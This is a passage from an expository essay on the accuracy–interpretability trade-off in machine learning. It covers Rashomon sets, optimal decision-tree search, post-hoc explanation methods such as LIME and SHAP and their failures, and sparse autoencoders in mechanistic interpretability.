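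That theorem applies to scorecards and neural networks alike because it requires only counts of right and wrong predictions. No comparable count exists for how well people understand a model. Even the fairness result depends on its definitions. Grote and Buchholz report that Beigang (2023) used methods from causal inference to revise the two fairness measures so that a model can satisfy both. An impossibility proof for accuracy and interpretability would be even more open to this response, because people agree less on what the revised definition would have to preserve.

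The constructions above lend some plausibility to Crook and colleagues' claim that the conflict is unavoidable on some real-world tasks, but they don't establish it. The parity switches and the points that are hard for a threshold tree were deliberately designed as bad cases. To apply the same reasoning to loans, one would have to show that default depends on the inputs in a way that no readable model of any kind can express, which requires evidence about borrowers and can't be established by proof alone.

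## Why an accurate interpretable model often exists, and how hard it is to find

Under Fazelpour's condition, a trade-off exists only when no interpretable model has a loss within a chosen margin of the best. Searching the interpretable models for an accurate one checks this directly, but can take a lot of computing. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, propose a shortcut. They argue that when very many models fit a data set about equally well, some of them are probably simple, and that an analyst can often tell that many good models exist before finding a simple one.

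### Counting the good models

In Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman borrowed the title for data sets that many different models describe about equally well. The Rashomon set, as in Fazelpour's condition, contains the models in a class H whose training loss is within a margin ε of the lowest. Semenova and colleagues compare its size with that of the whole class:

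Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of H.

"Size" means the number of models in a finite class, or the volume in a class with continuous weights. If H contains 100,000 rule lists and 1,000 of them are within the margin, the ratio is 1%.

A lender cares about new borrowers, so Semenova and colleagues also define a true Rashomon set, which uses risk in place of training loss. If this set contains at least one interpretable model, then with high probability the lowest training loss among interpretable models is at most ε plus a small margin above the lowest risk in H. With 8,000 loans and 95% confidence, that margin is 1.4 percentage points. Nobody can check whether the set contains an interpretable model, because the models' true risks are unknown.

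The ratio affects the odds that the supposition holds. If the interpretable models were a random sample of H, and H had 100,000 models of which 1% were good, a sample of 526 would include a good one with a probability of about 99.5%. If only 0.1% were good, the same probability would require a sample of 5,156. Real interpretable models are not a random sample, and the paper presents this case as artificial. Its main theorem relies on distances between models instead.

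### From balls of models to simple models

Suppose a lender uses the rule "predict default when debt exceeds c% of income". H allows any value of c, and the interpretable models are those where c is a multiple of five, which a loan officer can remember. Suppose also that every cut-off from 41 to 58 has a loss within the margin. The ranges 41–46, 47–52 and 53–58 don't overlap, and each is wide enough that it must contain a multiple of five. The lender therefore knows, without testing any interpretable models, that at least three are accurate. If only the cut-offs from 46 to 49 were within the margin, that range would be too narrow to guarantee a multiple of five, and it doesn't contain one.

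The theorem extends this reasoning to models with many parameters:

1. Define a distance between models, such as the average difference between their predictions. A ball of radius δ around a model contains all the models within distance δ of it.
2. Assume that every model in the Rashomon set has an interpretable model within distance δ. This is the approximation assumption.
3. Assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that for some constant K, two models at distance d differ in loss by at most K × d. Good models then tend to have good neighbours.
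4. Count how many balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping. This is the set's packing number. Each ball contains an interpretable model, and these models are all different because the balls don't overlap.

So the Rashomon set contains at least as many interpretable models as its packing number. Learning theory also bounds how far these models' risk can exceed their training loss, and the bound depends on the complexity of the simple class rather than that of H.

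Both assumptions are necessary. If the interpretable models are concentrated in one part of H, a large Rashomon set elsewhere can contain none of them. If the loss is not smooth, good models may be scattered among bad ones, so that no ball contains only good models. Squared error on bounded predictions is smooth in the required sense, but a count of mistakes is not, because a tiny change in a borrower's score can flip the prediction.

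The existence of an accurate interpretable model also depends more on the approximation assumption than on the size of the Rashomon set. The best model h* has an interpretable neighbour within δ, whose loss is at most Kδ higher. If Kδ is no more than ε, that neighbour is in the Rashomon set, even if there are few other good models. A large set guarantees a greater number of interpretable models. It can also help when the approximation is coarser, provided that the loss around the good models varies less than K allows.

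### Similar scores as a clue

Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 classification data sets from a public repository. They ran five algorithms on each: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, which can separate classes with a curved boundary. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they used a margin of five percentage points and sampled 250,000 decision trees, each seven levels deep, for every split of the data into training and test cases. On every data set where the ratio was large, the five algorithms' scores were within about five points of one another. Test scores on these data sets were also close to training scores.

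This suggests a rule of thumb that takes little effort to apply. If several standard algorithms score about the same, the Rashomon set may be large, and a longer search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. Similar scores don't guarantee this, since they also occurred on some data sets where the ratio was small. The algorithms might also have found nearly the same model, so it helps to check how often their predictions differ. If logistic regression is among the algorithms that scored well, the rule is less useful because the lender already has a fairly simple model. He could still take the similar scores as a reason to look for something simpler, such as a scorecard with whole-number points.

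The ratios that the paper calls large are on the order of 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent. They are this tiny in large part because the count includes every possible labelling of a tree's end points. A full tree seven levels deep has 128 end points, which can be labelled "default" or "repay" in about 3 × 10³⁸ ways, and nearly all of these are bad. A good share of all arrangements of forks could therefore still be accurate once their end points have sensible labels. But this way of counting makes the ratio useful only for comparing data sets within one class of models, and a lender can't treat it as the chance that a randomly chosen scorecard will do well.

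### How noise favours simple models

Data about people are often noisy, meaning that the recorded inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one later loses his job. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that such noise leads to simpler models in four steps.

First, noise increases the variance of the loss. Suppose a model misjudges 10% of borrowers, and then chance flips 20% of the outcomes. The error rate rises from 10% to 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%. When the loss is 0 or 1, its variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, so the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

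Second, a higher variance makes training scores less reliable. The paper derives a limit on how far the risk of a good model can exceed its training loss. The main term is

√(2σ² log(N/p) / n),

where σ² is the highest variance among the good models, N is the number of good models, n is the number of training cases, and p is the accepted probability that the limit fails. If σ² rises from 0.09 to 0.19, this term grows by nearly half.

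Third, the analyst notices the problem and chooses a simpler class. Analysts usually check a model by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly fit it on part of the data and test it on the rest. Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four data sets and used cross-validation to choose the depth of CART trees. The more noise they added, the shallower the trees they chose. When they used cross-validation with boosted ensembles, they chose fewer trees as the noise increased.

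Fourth, the simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio. An extra level of forks adds bad trees faster than good ones. The paper proves this for full decision trees if the end points of good trees have clear majorities and enough inputs predict poorly. In its experiments on 14 data sets, the ratio fell as trees grew from one level to seven. On six data sets, a related ratio, which counts distinct sets of predictions instead of models, fell as linear models grew from one input to four. If a large share of the simpler class is good, the earlier argument about balls of models suggests that even simpler models may be good too.

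Accuracy improves at the third step, which reduces estimation error, the extra risk that comes from limited data. With ten times as many loans, the analyst would have less reason to simplify, although the outcomes would be just as noisy. The fourth step concerns the share of models in the class that are good. This share can rise simply because the class has become smaller, since restricting H to a subset adds no good models.

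Noise also has an effect that doesn't depend on what the analyst does. If chance flips each label with probability ρ, every difference in risk between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. For example, two models with error rates of 10% and 14% have error rates of 26% and 28.4% after 20% of the labels are flipped, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2.4. More models therefore fall within a fixed margin of the best one. Another experiment in the 2023 paper, which added up to 25% label noise to 12 data sets, had results consistent with this. On average, the number of good trees up to four levels deep rose with the noise. On most of the data sets, the good models' predictions also differed more from one another. According to the paper, the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

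Random flips of this kind shrink the gap, but the 10% model still makes fewer mistakes than the 14% model. The remaining 2.4 points might matter to a lender with millions of loans.

### Rudin's answer to Breiman

Rudin uses these results to argue that accuracy and simplicity generally don't conflict when many different models fit equally well, because a large collection of good models usually includes simple ones. Breiman had noticed that many models often fit equally well, but he also held that accuracy conflicts with simplicity.

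Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and interpretability because he compared extremes, with linear models and CART trees at one end and forests and neural networks at the other. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which allows GAMs and small trees whose splits an algorithm has chosen jointly. CART chooses splits one at a time, so a more accurate tree of the same size might exist for Breiman's letter data. Rudin grants that computers in 1984, when Breiman and his co-authors published CART, could not have searched for such a tree.

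Rudin's answer applies to noisy problems. In a noise-free problem, the input determines the label. A photograph of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. Rudin observes that large neural networks dominate image and language tasks, which she classes as noise-free, but have brought little improvement on noisy ones. She points out that many of Breiman's problems were noisy, while many machine learning researchers worked on noise-free ones. In her view, neither statisticians nor machine learning researchers understood until recently when a trade-off occurs.

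One of Rudin's own projects, which began in 2007, was to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the regression models, and their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data and redefine the problem. She reports that this made the predictions more accurate overall. This is a single case and she gives no figures for the improvement, but it shows how an interpretable model can lead to better predictions even when that type of model predicts no better than the alternatives on the same data.

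How noisy a problem is depends on the available inputs as well as on the subject. Defaults may look random to a lender who records only age, income and debt, but much less random to one who also sees every bank transaction. The second lender may therefore have more to gain from a complicated model. Noise is one reason to expect an accurate simple model, but such a model can also exist without noise. For example, the staircase lamp with two switches is noise-free, and a tree with two levels predicts it perfectly.

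### Where the argument can fail

A large set of accurate models does not always contain a simple one. For example, a lamp might be on only when an odd number of its ten switches are up. A decision tree can predict the lamp's state perfectly by testing all ten switches on every branch, in an order that can differ between branches. There are more than 10²²⁴ such trees, each with 1,024 end points. A branch that stops before testing all ten switches is right only half the time, so any tree within five percentage points of perfect accuracy needs more than 900 end points.

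Adding noise doesn't change this result much. If a faulty sensor misreports the lamp 20% of the time, the full trees are right 80% of the time, but trees with fewer than ten levels are still right only half the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem about balls of models, whose approximation assumption fails here because small trees don't approximate the full ones. Rudin makes the same assumption when she says that noise removes the trade-off. Counting good models can't show whether the assumption holds for a particular data set.

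An approximation may also be far too large to read, even if it belongs to a class of models that sounds simple. Approximation theory offers many guarantees of the kind the theorem needs, and Semenova and colleagues list several in their 2019 paper. One covers functions that, like decision trees, are constant on each of N regions. For a suitably smooth target with d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving the error therefore takes twice as many regions with one input, but 1,024 times as many with ten.

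The theorem's notion of simplicity is mathematical. In Rudin's polynomial example, a ball around a complicated polynomial may contain one of lower degree. The lower-degree polynomial is smoother, but a loan officer might not understand either one. To apply the theorem to human understanding, an analyst has to choose a class of models that people can follow, then show that this class approximates the good models.

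The margin determines how much less accurate a model can be and still count as equally good. With a margin of five percentage points, the single tree and the forest count as equally good on Breiman's breast cancer data, although the tree makes twice as many mistakes. The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. If 4% of borrowers default, the rule "predict repayment for everybody" is within five points of a perfect model. That rule is easy to understand but useless for deciding whom to refuse. A lender would do better to set the margin according to what the extra mistakes would cost. A smaller margin gives a smaller Rashomon set, so there is less reason to expect it to contain a simple model.

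### A readable rule that is hard to find

Even if an accurate interpretable model exists, finding it may take too long. The standard example in learning theory is the 3-term DNF formula (disjunctive normal form), which joins three lists of conditions with "or". A lender's formula might be:

predict default if (late payments and high debt) or (no job and no savings) or (new account and previous default).

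A loan officer could easily follow this. Suppose some formula of this form matches every past loan, but nobody knows which one. Learning theorists proved in the 1980s that finding such a formula is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast on every data set would also give fast methods for many other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

One of these problems is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. An analyst can translate the map into loan records, with one defaulter for each country and one repayer for each border. Some 3-term formula fits all the records exactly when three colours are enough, with each term picking out the countries of one colour. A fast method for learning 3-term formulas would therefore also solve the map-colouring problem quickly.

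The problem becomes easy if the learner may write the rule in another form. By the ordinary laws of logic, the lender's formula is equivalent to eight shorter conditions that must all hold:

(late payments or no job or new account) and (late payments or no job or previous default) and … and (high debt or no savings or previous default).

Each of the eight conditions takes one item from each of the three original lists. With five items in each list, there would be 125 conditions. Formulas of this kind, called 3-CNF (conjunctive normal form), include every 3-term DNF formula and many others.

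To learn one, the computer starts with all possible "or" conditions of up to three items. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, there are 10,700 of them. It crosses out every condition that some past defaulter fails to meet, then predicts default for applicants who meet all the remaining conditions. It never crosses out the conditions that make up the true rule, because every defaulter meets them. Every past repayer fails at least one of the true rule's conditions, so the learned formula gets all the training cases right.

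The computer can do this quickly, but the result may be a list of thousands of conditions. With enough data, the list is guaranteed to be accurate on new cases, although the larger class needs more data for the same guarantee. A short formula that is at least as accurate exists, but it takes too long to find, so the lender ends up with an unreadable one. Limited computing time causes this loss of interpretability, which can occur even when approximation error is zero in both classes.

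The example has two limits. The crossing-out method needs noise-free labels, since a single mislabelled case could make it cross out part of the true rule. And NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't rule out fast searches on the data that lenders and hospitals have.

### Searching for the best small tree

Finding the most accurate decision tree of a given size is also NP-hard. CART avoids this problem by choosing the fork that looks best at each step. This approach can fail in cases like the staircase lamp, where the two switches together predict the lamp's state perfectly, but neither looks like a useful first fork because neither helps predict it alone.

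Trying every possible decision tree is infeasible. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees with four levels and only twenty yes-or-no inputs. Checking them all at a million trees per second would take more than 260,000 years.

Methods for finding optimal trees get the same answer with far less work. They usually minimise

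share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of end points,

where λ is a penalty for size. If λ is 0.02, an extra end point is worthwhile only if it prevents at least two mistakes per hundred cases. Once an algorithm has fixed the first fork, the cases on its two sides form separate problems, so it can find the best tree for each side and add the two results. It stores each result, because different sequences of questions often lead to the same group of cases. It also discards a partial tree as soon as it can show that no way of completing the tree would beat the best one found so far.

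Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) report in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that recent methods of this kind can typically find optimal trees of limited size for real data sets in seconds. On average, these trees offer a better balance of size and accuracy than trees built one fork at a time. The algorithm uses an important shortcut for the bottom two levels. It counts how often each input, and each pair of inputs, occurs among the defaulters and among the repayers. It can then calculate the errors of every two-level tree by adding and subtracting these counts, without going through the cases again.

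### Finding all the good trees

Some methods list the whole Rashomon set of small trees. A hospital could then look through the list for a tree that avoids a test it doesn't trust, or a lender for one with similar error rates in two groups, without building these preferences into the original search. But with just ten inputs and four levels, the list may contain more than 10¹² trees.

SORTD, the method of Arslan and colleagues, lists the trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any time. It begins with the optimal tree, then keeps a sorted list of solutions for each side of every possible fork. Suppose the two best solutions on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32, where lower is better. The best combination scores 0.20. Switching to the second-best solution on the right gives 0.42, and switching on the left gives 0.50, so SORTD returns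 the tree that scores 0.42 next and keeps the other for later. In tests on 30 data sets, it was up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS, an earlier method that lists the trees unsorted. It usually took less than ten seconds to list up to a million trees of at most five levels.

Heile and colleagues tried larger problems, on which exact methods become very slow. Their method, PRAXIS, finds an approximate Rashomon set. For each possible fork, it uses a quick rule of thumb to complete the tree on both sides. If the completed tree scores worse than the limit for the set, PRAXIS drops that fork; otherwise it explores both sides in the same way. Every tree it returns is within the limit, but it may miss a good tree if the rule of thumb does badly on one branch. On 22 data sets where the complete set was known, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average.

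The table gives their run times for trees of up to five levels, with λ = 0.02 and a limit 3% above the best score. A dash means the method needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no inputs | PRAXIS | SORTD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4,966 | 44 | 0.1 seconds | 7 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 seconds | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
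| Bank | 45,211 | 97 | 2 seconds | 30 minutes | – |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 seconds | 18 hours | – |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours | – |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | – | – |

PRAXIS can also search for a single best tree. On a data set of 39,644 news items with 196 inputs, it found the optimal tree in under three minutes. One exact method, STreeD, took more than twenty hours, and another, GOSDT, ran out of memory. When PRAXIS searched with the 3% limit, its best tree matched STreeD's exact optimum on every data set where both methods finished.

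These methods still need yes-or-no inputs, so an analyst must first turn income into questions such as "is income above 30,000?". The best tree is then the best only for those thresholds. The trees are also shallow. At seven levels, SORTD failed to finish within 150 hours on data sets that took PRAXIS 11 seconds. PRAXIS slows down when the Rashomon set is very large, because its running time and memory use grow with the number of trees it finds. On one data set with 3,140 cases and 451 inputs, it took 50 minutes and used 29 gigabytes of memory.

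The limit in these searches is also relative to the best small tree. A million trees within 3% of that tree's score may all be much less accurate than a boosted ensemble, so their number alone does not rule out a trade-off. To find out, the lender has to compare the best of them with the ensemble on test data.

An exact search helps explain a poor result. When a CART tree misclassifies many more training cases than an ensemble, the cause may be the limit on the tree's size or CART's choice of forks. If an exact method shows that no tree of up to five levels fits those cases much better, the lender can rule out the choice of forks as the cause. He might still find a more accurate interpretable model by supplying different thresholds, or by trying a scorecard or a GAM.

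## Explaining a model after training instead of restricting it

A lender that can't find an interpretable model as accurate as its boosted ensemble can keep the ensemble and explain its predictions after training. The most common methods are local surrogates, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. A model with two inputs is enough to show how each works.

Suppose the ensemble predicts the risk of default from whether an applicant has high debt and whether she has made late payments. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. One applicant has both problems, so her predicted risk is 36%, and she wants to know why the lender turned her down. (The figures are invented. The last column belongs to the first method below.)

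| High debt | Late payments | Ensemble's prediction | Local surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36% | 35% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 16% | 19% |
| No | No | 4% | −5% |

### Three explanations of one refusal

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the complicated model's behaviour near one case:

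1. Make artificial applicants by changing some of the real applicant's inputs.
2. Run the ensemble on each of them.
3. Give each one a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real applicant and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted results.

Only four records are possible here. Suppose the applicant's own record has a weight of 9, the records with one change a weight of 3, and the record with two changes a weight of 1. The best-fitting linear formula is then

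risk ≈ −5 + 16 × (high debt) + 24 × (late payments),

in percentage points, where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. By this account, late payments contributed more to the refusal than debt did. The formula is one point off at the applicant's own record and nine points off at the record least like hers, where it gives an impossible negative risk. LIME aims only for local fidelity, a good match near the case in question.

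*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the gap between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the features. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average is 16%, so her prediction of 36% leaves 20 points to divide. Someone who learns only that she has high debt would expect a risk of 22%, the average of 36% and 8%. Debt therefore adds 6 points, and learning about the late payments adds the other 14. In the opposite order, each adds 10 points. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives 8 points to debt and 12 to late payments.

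With more inputs, the attribution to input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where M is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the inputs in S. The factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of adding up contributions satisfies three conditions. The contributions must sum exactly to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and an input that matters at least as much in a new model must not get less credit there. LIME breaks the first condition in the example, where its total is 35% instead of 36%. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so in practice software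 estimates the values from a sample.

These numbers are easy to misread. SHAP gives debt 8 points, but if the applicant paid off her debt, her predicted risk would fall by 20 points, from 36% to 16%. The 8 points are part of a comparison with the average across all applicants, half of whom also have high debt.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds the changed record x′ by minimising

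λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the applicant's record, y′ is the prediction she would like and d measures how far apart two records are. The computer raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. In the example, no search is necessary. The lender would have accepted her with less debt (16%) or without the late payments (8%). Both statements are true, but only the first gives her something to do, since she can't undo late payments.

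For numerical inputs, the 2017 paper divides each change by that input's median absolute deviation, which measures how far its values typically lie from their median. If the deviation is 10,000 for income and 5 percentage points for the debt ratio, earning 5,000 more counts as much as cutting the debt ratio by 2.5 points. Adding up the scaled changes favours explanations that alter only one or two inputs.

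A poor choice of distance can produce impossible records. The same paper explains a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test scores and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced records with a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although these did reveal that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that the predictions were independent of race, because it describes only one way to change the prediction.

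### What the lender pays instead

All three methods require only the ensemble's predictions for chosen inputs. The lender can therefore still choose any model in the hypothesis class H, so the trade-off in its usual form does not arise.

He pays partly in computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. He also has a second model to check for mistakes. But the main cost is in fidelity. LIME chooses the explanation g from a class G of simple models by minimising

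L(f, g) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g matches the ensemble f near the applicant and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability.

The subset inequality applies to this choice too, with the ensemble's predictions in place of the borrowers' outcomes. The best short explanation cannot match the ensemble more closely than the best explanation of any length. A scorecard can have an advantage on a small data set because it has less estimation error. Short explanations lack this advantage because the lender can create as many artificial applicants as his computer can handle, which lets him make the estimation error of a longer explanation small too.

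A given type of explanation can't account for every model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an image model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by greying out patches, so it can't explain a label that depends on the tone of the whole picture. They also concede that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the example being explained, and suggest showing users an estimate of how well the explanation fits the model.

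### Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, so a lender could use it instead of the black box. Any explanation the lender needs alongside the black box must therefore misdescribe it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such an explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.

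The 90% figure is hypothetical, and actual methods may do worse. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests of feature-importance methods, the family that includes LIME and SHAP. The best method tested only approached 85% agreement with the black box.

Rudin's argument works well against a surrogate for a whole model. If a short rule list reproduced every one of the ensemble's predictions, the lender should use the rule list instead. The argument works less well against explanations of single decisions. The statement "with less debt, you would have been accepted" is incomplete, but it is exactly true of the lender's model, and he can confirm it by running the model once. Nobody could replace the ensemble with that statement. The lender can also run a surrogate and the ensemble on every application, and withhold the surrogate's explanation from the tenth of applicants for whom the two disagree.

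Rudin's more serious objection is that comparing predictions does not show whether an explanation gives the right reasons. Models of criminal reoffending usually rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data she has worked with. A surrogate that uses race could therefore match the predictions of a model that does not. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica was mistaken to infer from such a surrogate that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, depends on race. To detect the mistake, an analyst would have to change race in the model's inputs while keeping everything else fixed, which requires access to the model.

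Rudin also objects that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. She shows a photograph of a husky whose map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". Both maps highlight the dog's face, so they don't show why the network chose one label over the other. Papers often include only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the problem.

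### Explanations as idealizations

Scientists often find it useful to distort reality deliberately, which philosophers of science call idealization. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions between real particles make almost no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and leaving them out helps people see what does matter.

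The philosopher Will Fleisher defended LIME on these grounds in 2022. As Sullivan summarises his argument, feature-importance methods simplify the model, pick out the inputs that make a difference, and focus on the pattern behind one decision. If so, a surrogate can still help someone understand a refusal even though it calculates differently from the ensemble and disagrees with it on some cases. Rudin's argument works only if an imperfect match gives no worthwhile understanding, and the gas law is a counterexample to that as a general claim.

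An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues supports Fleisher's side. They trained a model to sort online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test posts had the same headers, so the test score did not reveal this flaw. LIME's linear formula did, although it was only an approximation of the model.

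Sullivan agrees that an explanation may contain falsehoods, but she thinks it matters which ones. She uses an account by the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution is her example of one that failed this standard. To save computation, its designers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the designers later dropped the assumption. Sullivan finds that feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations often fail this standard too.

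LIME's formula for the refused applicant fails it too. Debt alone adds 4 points of risk relative to an applicant with neither problem, and late payments alone add 12. If these effects added up, her risk would be 20% and the lender would accept her. Having both problems at once adds another 16 points, which is why she is refused. The formula has no term for the combination and spreads its effect over the two inputs. The applicant can still learn from it that paying off her debt would get her the loan, since it predicts a risk of 19% where the ensemble gives 16%. But it would mislead a loan officer who wanted to know how the ensemble treats people with both problems.

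So an unfaithful explanation may still be useful, but somebody has to check that its distortions are harmless for the intended purpose. This takes four runs of the model in the example, but is much harder for a model with hundreds of inputs.

### Tests of fidelity

There is no standard measure of how good an explanation is, and researchers mostly test explanations for failures instead. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* notes that if a user receives explanations from LIME and a close variant of it, researchers have no agreed way to tell which is more useful.

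Fazelpour cites the sanity checks for saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018 as one reason to doubt post-hoc explanations. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever the network has learned, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. Maps from simple gradients did change, but maps from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed and largely traced the edges of objects in the picture. The checks can expose a bad method but can't show that a method is good, because a map may change when the weights change and still mislead people about the trained network.

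A dishonest lender could also fool the explanation. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial records, and many of these are unrealistic, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. A lender could train a second model to detect them, then decide real applications by race and artificial ones by a harmless rule. The explanations would mostly describe the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind in 2020, and Sullivan reports that they hid the most important input from both LIME and SHAP. She also cites a later attack on counterfactual explanations, which exploits the fact that a search can end at different answers. A regulator therefore can't rely on such explanations to audit a company that has something to hide, though these attacks don't show that explanations of honestly built models are often wrong.

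In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit that also applies to models that weren't built to mislead. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

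For example, suppose two models predict default from income alone. Both give an applicant who earns 30,000 a risk of 25%, and both have an average prediction of 15%. Completeness requires the attribution to income to equal the difference, which is 10 points in both models. But in one model the risk falls as income rises above 30,000, and in the other it climbs for a while before it falls. The applicant therefore can't learn from the attribution whether a small pay rise would lower her risk.

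Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs, provided that the class of models is rich enough to include such shapes, as moderately sized neural networks are. They show that any rule for guessing from the attribution which of two behaviours the model has near the applicant does no better in the worst case than a coin toss, because its rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model add up to at most 1.

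A worst case might never come up in practice, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular data sets and three image data sets. For twenty test cases per network, they varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range to see how the network behaved. They checked whether the attributions could predict which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better than random guessing on some tabular tasks, but no method did on images.

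SHAP values still correctly divide the gap between one prediction and the average. The problem is that people often use them to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that treated near-zero Shapley values as evidence that eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured outcome, and recommend instead running the model on the changed inputs, much as a counterfactual search does.

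*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution fails even for some extremely simple functions when a single group of inputs is correlated. It also shows that crediting groups of inputs, rather than each input separately, can avoid the problem. In the loan example, a separate figure for "high debt together with late payments" would record the 16 points that neither problem causes alone.

### Reading a network's internal steps

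Most of these tests compare an explanation with what a model outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the values inside the model, layer by layer. For example, one program can determine whether an odd number of switches are up by counting those that are up and checking the total. Another can start from "no" and reverse its answer at every switch that is up. Each program is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the other, but neither is explanatorily faithful because their steps differ. Similarly, the surrogate that relies on race in Rudin's example may match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them.

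Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe those internal steps in finished neural networks. Single units are a poor place to start, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity x of a layer as a combination of a few entries from a much larger list of "features". In its basic form, training minimises

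‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|zⱼ|,

where x̂ is the activity as rebuilt from the features and zⱼ is the strength of feature j. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Researchers then look at the texts or images that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what it stands for.

The original network is unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same. The explanation again loses some fidelity, because x̂ only approximates x and the names are guesses that need testing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from networks with billions of parameters. They also list several ways in which the method fails. Some features never become active, while others are duplicates or divide one concept among several entries. In absorption, a specific feature becomes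 active in place of a general one in some cases, so the general feature is inactive where its name suggests it should be active.

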